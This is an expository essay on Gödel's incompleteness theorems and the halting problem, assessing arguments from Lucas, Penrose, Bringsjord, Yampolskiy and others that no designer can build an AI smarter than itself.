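# Gödel's incompleteness theorems and whether they limit a person's or a group's ability to design a more intelligent AI

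## What Gödel's theorems say and what they assume

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. They concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so explicit that a machine can check any proof written in them. Roughly, the first theorem states that every consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. The second states that no such system can prove its own consistency.

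The results came as a surprise. David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of the day, had assumed in 1928 that the standard axioms of arithmetic settle every arithmetical question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, Gödel announced the first theorem in a casual remark at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930. John von Neumann, who was in the audience, worked out the second theorem on his own within weeks, then learned that Gödel already had it.

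People have since drawn much wider conclusions from the theorems, such as the claim that no mind can design a mind more intelligent than itself, and perhaps that no group of minds can either. Whether such conclusions follow depends on the exact content of the theorems, including several conditions that popular versions tend to omit.

### The vocabulary

A formal system has a precisely defined language, a set of axioms and a set of inference rules. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, describes such a system in terms of two computer programs. One checks whether a string of symbols is a statement of the language, and the other checks whether each step in a supposed proof applies the rules correctly. Both programs use only the shape of the symbols, not their meaning.

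A computer can therefore list a system's theorems by going through all strings of symbols in order of length, keeping those that pass the proof check and printing the last line of each. The list never ends, but every theorem eventually appears on it. However, being able to list the theorems doesn't guarantee being able to decide whether a given statement is one. If a statement hasn't appeared after a billion steps, it may still appear later, and the list alone provides no point at which to stop waiting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this difference between what a machine can list and what it can decide as the abstract essence of the first theorem.

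A system "proves" a statement when a proof of it exists in the system, whether or not anyone has found it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may be unsound. In *Archive for July, 2011*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) gives the example of someone who believes that a giant purple boogeyman lives on the moon. The belief is false but may be consistent with everything else the person believes about boogeymen.

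The standard formal system for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) is Peano arithmetic, or PA. A few of its axioms state basic facts about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. Alone, these form a very weak system called Robinson arithmetic. PA adds induction, the principle that if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, but a simple program can recognise them all.

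Con(T) is the arithmetical statement that a formal system T is consistent. Gödel gave every proof a code number, so T's consistency can be expressed as the statement that no number is the code of a proof in T of 0 = 1.

### The two theorems and their conditions

Here is the first theorem in the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, which needs a weaker assumption than Gödel's original:

> Let F be a consistent formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic. Then there is a sentence R in the language of F such that F proves neither R nor the negation of R.

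And the second:

> Let F be a consistent formal system that contains elementary arithmetic. Then F does not prove Con(F).

Both theorems have three conditions, and without any one of them the conclusion can fail.

The first assumption is that a computer can recognise the axioms, and so list the theorems. If every true statement of arithmetic were an axiom, the system would be consistent and complete, but it would be useless because no program could tell which statements were axioms.

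The second assumption is that the system contains enough arithmetic. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of natural numbers but no multiplication, is complete, and a program can decide every question in it. Alfred Tarski showed that the same holds for elementary Euclidean geometry and for the elementary theory of the real numbers, even though the latter has both addition and multiplication. Those two theories cannot define the set of whole numbers, which Gödel's coding needs. Robinson arithmetic is enough for the first theorem, while the usual proofs of the second need a little more, though still less than PA. Beyond that, the theorems apply however strong the system is. They apply, for example, to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, in which mathematicians can carry out all ordinary mathematics. Adding the missing sentence as a new axiom does not make a system complete, because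 the enlarged system has a missing sentence of its own.

The third condition is consistency, and an inconsistent system escapes the theorems only at a ruinous price, as the logic of contradiction will show.

The second theorem also requires Con(F) to express consistency in a natural way. Rosser devised an artificial definition of "provable" that picks out the same statements as the ordinary one if F is consistent, and F does prove its own "consistency" under that definition. This loophole is technical, since F still does not prove that its theorems, as ordinarily defined, contain no contradiction.

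### How the proof works

Gödel began by turning symbols into numbers. In his code, the sign for zero has the number 1 and the sign for "the number after" has the number 3. To code a string of signs, he raised the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on to the powers given by the signs' numbers, in order, and multiplied the results. The string for "the number after zero" becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24, and factorising 24 recovers the string. Proofs are sequences of strings, so they have numbers too. Checking a proof is then a calculation, and "F proves the statement with number y" becomes a claim that a number with a certain arithmetical property exists. Since F contains arithmetic, its language can express that claim.

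Next comes the construction that gives the proof its self-referential flavour. Take formulas with a blank in them, such as "__ is even". Each has a code number, and filling a formula's blank with that formula's own number is a mechanical operation, which arithmetic can also describe. Now consider this formula:

> Filling the blank in formula number __ with its own number gives a statement that F does not prove.

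This formula has a blank, so it has a number, q. Filling the blank with q gives G, the Gödel sentence of F. G is about the statement obtained by filling the blank in formula q with q, which is G itself. So G is true exactly when F does not prove G, and F itself proves this equivalence. Read literally, G is a long claim about natural numbers. People often gloss it as "I am not provable", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on this gloss, because the construction guarantees only that G has the same truth value as the sentence stating that F does not prove G.

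Suppose F proves G. Then some number codes the proof. F is strong enough to verify any particular calculation, so it also proves that G is provable. By the equivalence, F then proves the negation of G, so F is inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to the statement that F does not prove it. This is why G is often described as "true but unprovable", though both parts of that description assume that F is consistent.

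If F instead proved the negation of G, it would in effect prove that G has a proof when it has none. F would then be unsound, but it need not contain a contradiction, since no finite search through the numbers would expose the error. Gödel ruled this case out with an extra assumption, stronger than consistency. Rosser removed the need for that assumption by using a different sentence, R. In Aaronson's paraphrase, R amounts to the claim that any proof of R in F is longer than some disproof of R. If F proves R, one can search the finitely many shorter strings for a disproof. Finding one exposes a contradiction in F, and so does finding none, because F can verify that there is none. If F disproves R, a similar finite search also exposes a contradiction.

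The second theorem follows from the first half of this argument, which showed that if F is consistent, then F does not prove G. That reasoning is elementary enough to write out inside F, so F proves "if Con(F), then G". A consistent F therefore cannot prove Con(F), because it would then also prove G.

### The same result from computers

A shorter route to incompleteness goes through the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. The halting theorem states that no program does this correctly in every case. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the usual proof. If some program H could solve the problem, we could use it to write another program, Q, which takes the text of any program P as its input. Q uses H to determine whether P would halt if it ran on its own text. Q then loops forever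 if P would halt, and stops at once if P would not. When Q runs on its own text, it halts if and only if it does not halt, so H cannot exist.

Textbooks credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but the word "halt" does not occur there. Hamkins and Nenu found that Turing proved a near-identical result about whether a program ever prints a given symbol, and they conclude that he "essentially proved" the theorem. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis supplied the name in 1958.

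The step from halting to incompleteness uses Gödel's coding again, this time to express facts about programs in arithmetic. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem* relies on a lemma that gives, for any machine and any input, a formula of arithmetic that is true exactly when the machine accepts the input, meaning that it stops and answers yes. A similar formula is true exactly when the machine halts, whatever its answer. If a formal system with enough arithmetic were both sound and complete, we could find out whether any program halts by listing the system's proofs until we reached a proof of either "it halts" or "it never halts". Completeness guarantees that one of these proofs will appear, and soundness guarantees that its conclusion is true. This procedure would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists.

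This version assumes soundness, which is more than Rosser needed. Aaronson weakens the assumption to consistency by using a variant of the halting problem. A solver must answer yes if a machine accepts and no if it rejects. If the machine runs forever, the solver may give either answer, but it must give one. No program can solve this variant either. If one could, a programmer could convert it into a program that takes any machine's description, always stops, and reverses any answer that machine gives on its own description. Run on its own description, the program would have to reverse its own answer, which is impossible. A complete and consistent system would provide a solver, by the same method of listing proofs until an answer appears, so no such system exists, sound or not. Kleene had already published essentially the same argument in a 1967 textbook.

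If a program halts, PA proves that it halts, because the whole finite run can be written down and checked line by line. The true statements about halting that PA cannot prove are therefore all about programs that run forever. Con(F) is an example, because it is true exactly when a certain program never stops. That program goes through the theorems of F and stops if it finds 0 = 1.

The halting theorem shows that no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. It does not identify any one program whose behaviour nobody can work out, and people prove every day that particular programs halt or that they don't.

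### What a contradiction costs

An inconsistent system is complete but useless, because it proves every statement in its language. Suppose it proves both A and not-A, and let B be any statement. "A or B" follows from A, and B follows from "A or B" together with not-A. Charlesworth stresses that a single contradictory pair among any number of theorems is enough to yield a proof of 0 = 1.

The same system also proves Con(F), even though Con(F) is false. By the second theorem, if F meets all the conditions other than consistency and proves Con(F), then F is inconsistent, so a proof of Con(F) in F is no reassurance that F is consistent.

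A consistent system can have false axioms. If F is consistent, adding the false axiom "F is inconsistent" produces another consistent system. If the new axiom led to a contradiction, F alone would prove Con(F), which the second theorem rules out. Aaronson uses this example to show how much weaker consistency is than soundness.

### Unprovable where?

In both theorems, "unprovable" means unprovable in a particular system. Any statement that one system cannot prove is a theorem of another, if only because someone can add it as an axiom. Gödel therefore did not find truths that nobody can ever prove, although people often think he did.

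Some statements that Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove can be proved with stronger assumptions. For example, the set theory ZFC proves that PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot prove. Gerhard Gentzen also proved the consistency of PA in 1936, by assuming a form of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers to a certain range of infinite ordinals. The second theorem implies that PA cannot prove Gentzen's principle. Another example is Goodstein's theorem, which states that every number sequence of a certain kind eventually reaches zero. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove it.

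A system that proves PA consistent must prove something that PA does not, but it need not prove everything that PA does. Gentzen's argument needs only his new principle and a weak base of ordinary arithmetic, and some of PA's theorems cannot be proved from the two together. So adamconkey, a contributor to the question-and-answer site AI Stack Exchange, slightly overstates the result in saying that only a stronger system can prove a system consistent.

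The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mathematicians can conclusively establish the consistency of many systems, just not by an argument that the system itself contains. The second theorem therefore does not show that the consistency of PA is in doubt. A stronger system may prove what a weaker one cannot, but this has a limit in practice. If ZFC is consistent, there are arithmetical truths that it does not prove, and proving them would require principles beyond those that mathematicians now regard as unproblematic.

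### What the theorems leave out

Gödel's theorems concern which sentences a formal system can prove. They do not refer to minds, intelligence or speed. A proof counts whether it takes a second to find or longer than the age of the universe, so the theorems do not distinguish between two machines that search the same system, even if one is a million times faster. They also do not cover who wrote the system's axioms or what else that person could have written.

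Some conclude that the theorems have little to do with AI. Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?*, accepts that they limit formal methods but finds that they imply very little about restrictions on mathematical or computer practice. adamconkey points out that most people are intelligent without ever having heard of formal consistency. That is a fair point, although a theorem can apply to an agent that has never heard of it. Anyone who wants to derive a limit on designers has the harder task, because they must add premises connecting the sentences a system proves with the minds that someone can build.

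## How the theorems are used to argue that no one can design a smarter mind

The usual target of the argument is a prediction that the statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

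Strictly, surpassing people at design only means making better machines than people can make. But if people made the first ultraintelligent machine, it is itself a machine people can make, so it could make one better than itself. A proof that no designer can make anything smarter than itself would block the intelligence explosion at the start, when people try to build the first machine, and at every later generation.

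In *The Singularity*, a reply to critics of his earlier article, the philosopher David Chalmers splits the argument that AI will far surpass human intelligence into three stages. The first is that there will be human-level AI, the second is that if there is, AI above the human level (AI+) will soon follow, and the third is that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. Each stage assumes that no catastrophe, shortage of resources or lack of interest gets in the way. Chalmers also stipulates that each generation exceeds the last by at least some fixed amount, so that the gains cannot dwindle to nothing. The last stage relies on a "proportionality thesis", the thesis that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation.

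Many critics of the singularity hypothesis dispute how fast AI would improve. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind it have too little support, and in *Rebooting the Singularity* Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author reply to recent sceptics. Older critics called indefinite self-improvement a "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traces that label and notes that attempts to build such a system had failed for half a century. New evidence can settle these disputes, but critics who argue from Gödel make a stronger claim, that logic prevents anyone from designing even one mind smarter than their own.

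### The informal versions

People mostly make the argument in blog posts and online discussions, seldom in much detail. In a 2019 mailing-list exchange, one participant argued that nobody can completely understand their own mind, because that would take a bigger mind, and considered this the best argument against runaway self-improvement. Another replied that a system can become more intelligent by learning more facts or using faster algorithms, neither of which requires a complete model of itself. The first participant then made the weaker claim that an AI would have to work from an incomplete model of itself, and so might still improve, but never with certainty.

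In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) calls a similar difficulty the "Munchausen obstacle", after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and perhaps any system complex enough to improve itself is likewise too complex to understand itself. Yampolskiy adds that understanding may become exponentially harder as a system grows, so a system that fully understands itself at first could lose that understanding by improving. He offers this as a possibility, without proof. The squirrel is also an awkward example, because evolution produced its brain, and later ours, without any understanding.

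A forum post, *A System For Evolving Increasingly General Artificial Intelligence From Current Technologies*, appeals to Alfred Tarski instead of Gödel. Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly that language's true sentences. The proof resembles Gödel's. If such a formula existed, one could construct a sentence that is true exactly when the formula classes it as untrue. The post takes this to mean that nobody can accurately assess a system from within it, so a program would have to be more advanced than itself to evaluate its own performance.

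This goes well beyond Tarski's theorem, which rules out a definition of truth that covers every sentence of a language and uses only that language. The theorem doesn't prevent a program from timing itself or counting how many chess games it wins. The post itself notes that brains and the internet improve themselves all the time, and says they do so by relying on some external measure of success. It proposes such a measure for AI, the amount of storage space a program manages to occupy, and predicts an intelligence explosion on that basis. So the supposed impossibility applies only to a system with no outside test of its work, and engineers have no reason to build such a system.

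The most explicit appeal to Gödel is in Bill Benzon's post *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026), in a passage written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic. Benzon had asked Claude whether believers in self-improvement imagine an AI that sees its own code from outside, as a programmer would. He called this perspective "transcendental" and did not mention Gödel. Claude replied that a system cannot be both the object of an analysis and the framework for it without leaving something out. It described the problem as "Gödel's problem restated in engineering terms" and later credited Benzon with identifying it.

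The reply gets the theorem partly backwards. Gödel's coding lets a formal system describe its own proofs in full and state the question of its own consistency, but the system has no proof of the answer. Some truths about the system are indeed unprovable within it, but the reply gives no reason to think that improving the system depends on any of them. The reply also concludes that humans will have to keep supplying the external perspective. Gödel's theorems don't require that perspective to come from a human, and a second program could supply it.

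Claude's conclusion is narrower than the post's title suggests. In its reply, Claude accepts that evolutionary search already improves programs through blind variation and selection, and that AI systems will continue to improve rapidly. It denies only that an AI could improve itself by understanding itself completely.

### Bringsjord's argument from levels of computing power

In 2012, the logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord made a more technical argument in "Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle", a commentary on Chalmers's article. As Chalmers sets it out, the argument ranks systems by what they can compute, however long they take. Systems at level M2 can compute whatever an ordinary computer could with unlimited time and memory. Systems at level M3 can do more, such as solve the halting problem. Bringsjord argues that an M2 system can never create an M3 system, and that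 because ordinary AI is at M2, no chain of successors that starts from it will reach AI++.

The claim about creation is correct if creating means writing a program. Suppose an ordinary program could write another program that solved the halting problem. Then a program that ran the first and then the second would be an ordinary program that solves the halting problem, which is impossible by the halting theorem.

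The flaw in Bringsjord's argument is its unstated assumption that AI++ has to be at M3. Chalmers objects that minds within M2 can differ hugely in intelligence, in the ordinary sense of the word, since a mouse and Einstein could both belong to it. Bringsjord's argument doesn't show that even the cleverest people are near the top of that range. In a podcast interview (Mind Matters, *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord*, 2022), Bringsjord himself describes the predicted outcome as one in which people may be to the machines as mice are to people. If mice and people are both at M2, a gap of that size doesn't require a higher level.

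Bringsjord can reply that people are at M3, not M2. He makes this claim in his second argument, concluding that AI will never even match humans because it is stuck at M2. Chalmers finds little reason to believe that humans are at M3. He adds that if they are, some natural process in the brain must go beyond ordinary computation, and engineers might be able to use the same process in a machine. This also weakens the first argument, because an M2 system that could manipulate such processes, and not just exchange digital signals with the world, might build an M3 machine out of them.

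In a related argument that Yampolskiy summarises, Jiří Wiedermann places cognitive systems in an infinite hierarchy of ever harder problems, most of them beyond any computer. He puts an upper bound on human-level intelligence low in that hierarchy and argues that nobody can build machines above the Turing level in practice, because they would need information that no one can compute. Yet he also expects future machines to solve the same problems as humans, but much faster and more reliably, and most people who predict superhuman AI would accept such machines as examples of it.

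Yampolskiy also tries out a short proof that doesn't use levels. He supposes that a program cannot solve some problem, but rewrites itself into a version that can. The rewriting would then be part of how the original program solved the problem, which contradicts the assumption that it couldn't. Informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent was already as capable as the new one.

This proof depends on counting whatever a successor does as something its maker could do. By that definition, nothing can surpass its maker, and a programmer who loses every game to her own chess program is as good at chess as the program is. The definition is useful in the theory of computation, where only what a process eventually produces matters, but it can't be used to tell whether a new version will be better than the old one at the work people want done.

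### The argument premise by premise

A stronger argument than any of these can be put together from their parts:

1. The designer reasons as a consistent formal system.
2. Such a system cannot settle every question about itself.
3. What it cannot settle about itself, it cannot settle about any stronger system.
4. Designing a mind requires settling those questions about it.
5. Therefore, no designer can make a mind smarter than itself.

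The conclusion doesn't follow as worded, because premise 3 is about stronger formal systems and the conclusion is about smarter minds. The argument needs a further premise that a smarter mind is always a stronger formal system. The phrase "those questions" is also too vague, because a designer who cannot answer every question about a design may still be able to answer all the ones that matter.

We can close both gaps by specifying the question and defining "stronger". The question is whether the new mind's reasoning is consistent, and a stronger system is one that contains all the designer's axioms and rules and proves something more. Call the designer's system D and the successor's system S, and suppose that D designs a smarter S. By the added premise, S is stronger than D. By premise 4, D proves Con(S), the statement that S is consistent. D can also prove that any contradiction in D would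 be a contradiction in S, so D proves Con(D). But by the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent D with enough arithmetic cannot prove Con(D), so D did not design S.

This version of the argument is valid. Premise 2 follows from Gödel's theorem if premise 1 holds and the designer's system includes enough arithmetic. Premise 3 is also a theorem when the question is consistency and the designer can verify that the successor contains the designer's own system. If the successor reasons from quite different axioms, premise 3 needs a separate argument.

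That leaves premise 1, premise 4 and the added premise about smartness. Premise 1 is controversial. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose use Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds are not formal systems. The premise also treats the designer as fixed, although a person can learn something from an experiment and then reason from it. It also leaves open whether a team counts as a single system.

The informal versions depend mainly on premise 4, that improving a mind takes complete understanding of it. The mailing-list argument and the Munchausen obstacle both rely on it, as does Claude's reply when it discusses an AI redesigning itself. The forum post relies on the same assumption about evaluating a mind. Igor Aleksander, another of Chalmers's critics, states the premise outright, claiming that people cannot design something more intelligent than themselves until they know themselves completely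 and have a finished science of how the mind works. Bringsjord's argument does not use premise 4. It depends instead on a version of the added premise, in which a much smarter mind must belong to a higher level of computing power.

Chalmers answers Aleksander with examples of design that need much less understanding. Engineers might copy a brain in enough detail for the copy to work, then develop the theory by experimenting on it. Artificial evolution and machine learning might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one, in which case self-knowledge would hardly help. In 1965, Good thought that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would take a better understanding of the brain, or of thought, than people then had, but he never said that understanding had to be complete. He expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought that his own theory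 of the brain would explain part of its behaviour.

Premise 4 is also doubtful on purely logical grounds. If designing a mind requires a proof that its reasoning is consistent, then D cannot design even an exact copy of D, since D does not prove its own consistency. But computers copy programs easily, and programming students regularly write programs that print their own code, so making a program does not require proving that its reasoning is consistent.

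### Constructing, comprehending and certifying

The argument is appealing partly because "design" can mean constructing, comprehending or certifying a successor. Constructing one means producing a successor that works, whether or not anyone can explain why. Comprehending it, in the demanding sense used in the limiting theorems, means being able to answer every question about its behavior correctly. Certifying it means proving in advance that it is sound, safe or better than its maker.

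Someone who fully comprehended a system, in the sense of being able to answer every question about its behaviour, could say whether it will ever prove a contradiction. So a designer who cannot establish that a successor is consistent does not fully comprehend it. But a designer can certify some properties of a system without fully comprehending it. For example, a programmer can prove that a program always sorts a list correctly and still be unable to answer many other questions about it, such as how long it will take on a particular machine.

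People can build something without fully understanding it or proving that it will work. Companies build language models even though, as Claude's reply in Benzon's post points out, the weights are hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code. A program could even overwrite its own code with random symbols and, with extreme luck, become a much better program. This method is hopeless in practice, but it shows that no theorem about what the program can prove rules out that result.

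Yampolskiy asks a more practical question, whether any system can intentionally invent something more capable, and therefore more complex, than itself. In 2015 he called this the fundamental open problem of the field. He distinguishes two ways of finding improvements. One is to search all possible programs up to some length for one that provably does better, which would take far too long in practice. The other is to use scientific skill to engineer and test a replacement. The worry about complexity has a mathematical version, which concerns the length of programs rather than what anyone can prove about them.

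The repaired argument does show that a designer who reasons as a consistent formal system cannot prove the consistency of a successor that contains all of the designer's reasoning. If "designing" is replaced with "certifying as consistent", premise 4 becomes true by definition. The mailing-list participant eventually took a similar position, that an AI might improve itself but could not be certain of the result. How much this matters depends on whether a designer needs that proof or could reasonably rely on tests or a more limited guarantee.

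### What "more intelligent" could mean

The added premise treats intelligence as the ability to prove theorems. On this measure, one system is more intelligent than another if it proves everything the other does and something more. Many pairs of systems can't be ranked this way, because each proves something the other doesn't. The measure must also be limited to sound systems, because an inconsistent system proves everything and would otherwise count as the most intelligent.

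Most people who predict smarter machines mean machines that do better over a wide range of tasks, such as writing software, diagnosing diseases or finding proofs. This is hard to measure. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker, since a change that helps in one area often hurts in another. He also notes that a system trying to improve its general intelligence would have to test for levels of intelligence above its own, which he considered an unsolved problem. These difficulties make it hard to show that a successor is better, but it could still be better.

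Gödel's theorems do not limit how well a machine can perform solvable tasks. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, listing reasons why a singularity may never come, pointed out that no improvement in performance will make undecidable problems decidable. Yampolskiy (2017) agrees in *The Singularity May Be Near* but replies that a superintelligence does not have to solve such problems. There are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty, and a machine could be far better than people at solving them.

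Speed is the remaining candidate. Walsh holds that speed alone does not bring intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still cannot play chess. Yampolskiy is less sure, because IQ tests are timed and a faster thinker would score higher. He adds that an early processor such as the Intel 286 was too slow for live speech recognition but could do it if sped up. He suggests that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play chess decently, and he dismisses Walsh's argument as speculation until someone can test it on a simulated dog.

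Even so, Yampolskiy does not count buying more memory or a faster processor as recursive self-improvement, because the system gets no better at improving itself. Designing a faster kind of memory would count. Design of that sort could lead to a speed explosion, an idea that goes back to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that human-level AI systems design computer chips, and that each doubling of chip speed takes them two years of their own working time. Once the systems run on the faster chips, the next doubling takes one calendar year, then six months, then three. In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, though physical limits would stop the process long before that.

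Good defines the machine by its performance, which must far surpass people's in all their intellectual activities. Suppose a machine has the same axioms as its designer but finds in an hour proofs that would take the designer a century. It would far surpass the designer at mathematics, and premise 3 would not apply to it, because as a formal system it is no stronger than the designer.

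## Whether human designers are consistent formal systems

The repaired argument applies only to a designer who reasons as a consistent formal system. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that people do not reason that way. Most experts think both arguments fail. But their failure is not evidence that people do reason that way, and there are simpler reasons to doubt it.

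### The argument that minds are not machines

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, set out to refute mechanism, the view that a mind works as a machine does. By a machine he means something with a definite number of types of operation and a definite number of built-in assumptions. His argument has five steps:

1. Someone proposes a particular machine as a model of my mind.
2. I write down the machine's assumptions as axioms and its operations as rules of inference. Every run of the machine then corresponds to a proof, and whatever it can produce as true is a theorem of the resulting formal system.
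3. The machine must be able to do simple arithmetic, because I can. So if it is consistent, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
4. I can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that this sentence is true.
5. I can therefore do something the machine cannot, so it is not an adequate model of my mind.

The mechanist can add the missing Gödel sentence to the machine, but the new machine has its own. The mechanist might instead build a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences without end. Lucas answers that some finite rule must generate the additions, so the enlarged system still has a Gödel sentence. Random choices also make no difference if the machine chooses only among permitted steps, because the formal system covers everything the machine might do.

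Alan Turing objected in 1950 that a person who wins such a contest beats only one machine, and that another machine could have answered the question. Lucas thinks this misses the point, and compares the contest to a game in which the mechanist moves first by naming one machine that is supposed to equal a mind. In his view, any difference between the two, however trivial, refutes the mechanist's claim.

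### Opposite uses of one theorem

Lucas and Penrose argue that Gödel's limit does not apply to people, so no computer can match them. According to the design argument, a human designer cannot make anything smarter because the limit does apply to people. Nobody can consistently use both arguments. If people can see the truth of any system's Gödel sentence, they are not formal systems, and the first premise of the design argument is false.

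Even if Lucas is right, his conclusion is not much of an obstacle to Good's intelligence explosion. Lucas expects machines to outdo people in many respects, and he admits that the question they fail on is "a rather niggling, even trivial, question". A machine could fail on it and still be much better than people at designing machines.

If he is wrong, the consequences for the design argument depend on which mistake he made. Some critics describe people as consistent systems that cannot establish their own consistency, which is what the design argument requires. Others say people are inconsistent, which would make both arguments fail.

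### How anyone knows that the sentence is true

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows that if a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can also prove that conditional. A person needs to know that the system is consistent to assert the sentence itself, and the argument doesn't show that the person knows this.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect first read at a 1990 conference, Lucas (2003) replies that the mechanist has to supply this knowledge, because nobody should take a machine seriously as a model of the mind unless its sponsor vouches for its consistency. He would ask the mechanist whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent and a poor model. If it can't, there is something it cannot prove, so it must be consistent. Its Gödel sentence is then true, and the human can say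 so. Lucas thinks a mechanist who doesn't know the answer should find out.

The logic is correct, but the question is as hard as the original one. A system fails to prove its Gödel sentence exactly when it is consistent, so the mechanist must already know whether the machine is consistent in order to answer. The contest is also unfair, because the machine could derive the sentence too if someone gave it the same assurance as a new axiom. Lucas would call the result a different machine, but a person who accepts the mechanist's assurance also reasons from one more premise than before.

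Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, argues that a formal system could learn from an outside source, such as perception, that it is consistent, without contradiction. Gödel's theorem only prevents the system from establishing this with its own resources. Similarly, even a designer who is a formal system might get good outside evidence that a successor's reasoning is consistent.

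According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can say so without contradiction. There seem to be truths that a person, like a formal system, cannot consistently assert but others can.

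### A mind that cannot identify its own program

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that constructing a system's Gödel sentence requires detailed knowledge of the system. If a person's mind is a machine, it is an extremely complicated one, and the person may never find out which machine it is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benacerraf thinks Lucas's argument shows at most that either no formal system captures human arithmetical ability, or people cannot comprehend the one that does.

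Lucas considers this an evasion. He argues that if the mechanist offers a black box and won't say what is in it, mechanism has no content, because the box might contain a person. He also thinks that other mathematicians could help anyone who found the Gödel sentence too hard to work out. But mechanism may be true even if nobody can identify the right machine, just as a lottery may have a winning ticket that nobody can identify in advance. Help with the calculation also doesn't solve the main problem, which is telling whether a system as complicated as a brain is consistent. Writing out the Gödel sentence of a fully described system is routine, if tedious.

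Chalmers sets out the reasoning that would be needed as follows:

1. We know that we are sound.
2. We know that F captures our reasoning.
3. Therefore, we know that F is sound.

He finds the second premise very implausible, since introspection doesn't tell people which formal system they are. Penrose tried to do without this premise in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that if someone showed us F, we could check its axioms and rules one by one, because mathematicians would hardly rely on a rule they found dubious. Chalmers replies that F might be a simulation of an entire brain. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but a single "rule" may be about as complicated as the brain process, and nobody could tell by inspecting it that it was valid.

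In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) accepts that an unknowable algorithm of this kind is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. It would have to correctly answer questions that standard set theory cannot settle, and such questions played no part in our ancestors' survival. He thinks evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding instead. This is reasonable, but that capacity could also be computational, and the evolutionary argument is no reason to think otherwise.

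Penrose has a separate reply about artificial minds. Engineers might use machine learning or simulated evolution to produce a robot mathematician whose final program is too complicated for anyone to follow. He argues that they could still construct the formal system the robot embodies, because they would know the procedures that produced it. Even then, they would need a reason to believe the system is consistent, since a short, well-understood learning procedure can produce a program that contradicts itself.

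### Penrose's second argument

Penrose complains that nearly all his critics overlooked his main new argument, which does not require anyone to inspect the formal system F. Let "I am F" mean that F captures all the methods of mathematical proof that people could in principle use. Suppose that I am F. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Add the statement "I am F" to F, and call the result F′. The added statement is true by supposition, so F′ is sound too. Its Gödel sentence is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it. But I have just reached that sentence by reasoning from "I am F", and F′ contains that kind of reasoning, so F′ can prove it. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that I am not F, whichever formal system F is.

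Chalmers finds this argument much more challenging than the first. He traces the contradiction to the assumption that a reasoner knows, beyond doubt, that its own reasoning is sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, he shows that this assumption leads to a contradiction even if the reasoner is not a computer. Take a reasoner who can do ordinary arithmetic, draws simple logical conclusions and knows what it believes. Gödel's method gives a sentence H that amounts to "I do not believe H". The reasoner works out that if it believed H, it would also believe that it believed H, and so would believe a contradiction. Since it is certain that it never believes a contradiction, it concludes that it does not believe H. That conclusion is equivalent to H, so the reasoner now believes H and has contradicted itself.

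Penrose answers that a reasoner can safely trust itself if it asserts only a limited class of statements, and he chooses statements that a particular computation never halts. He imagines an oracle that asserts all the true statements of this kind and no false ones. The oracle can privately believe in its own soundness without contradiction, because a sentence like H is about what the oracle believes and so is not one of the statements it asserts.

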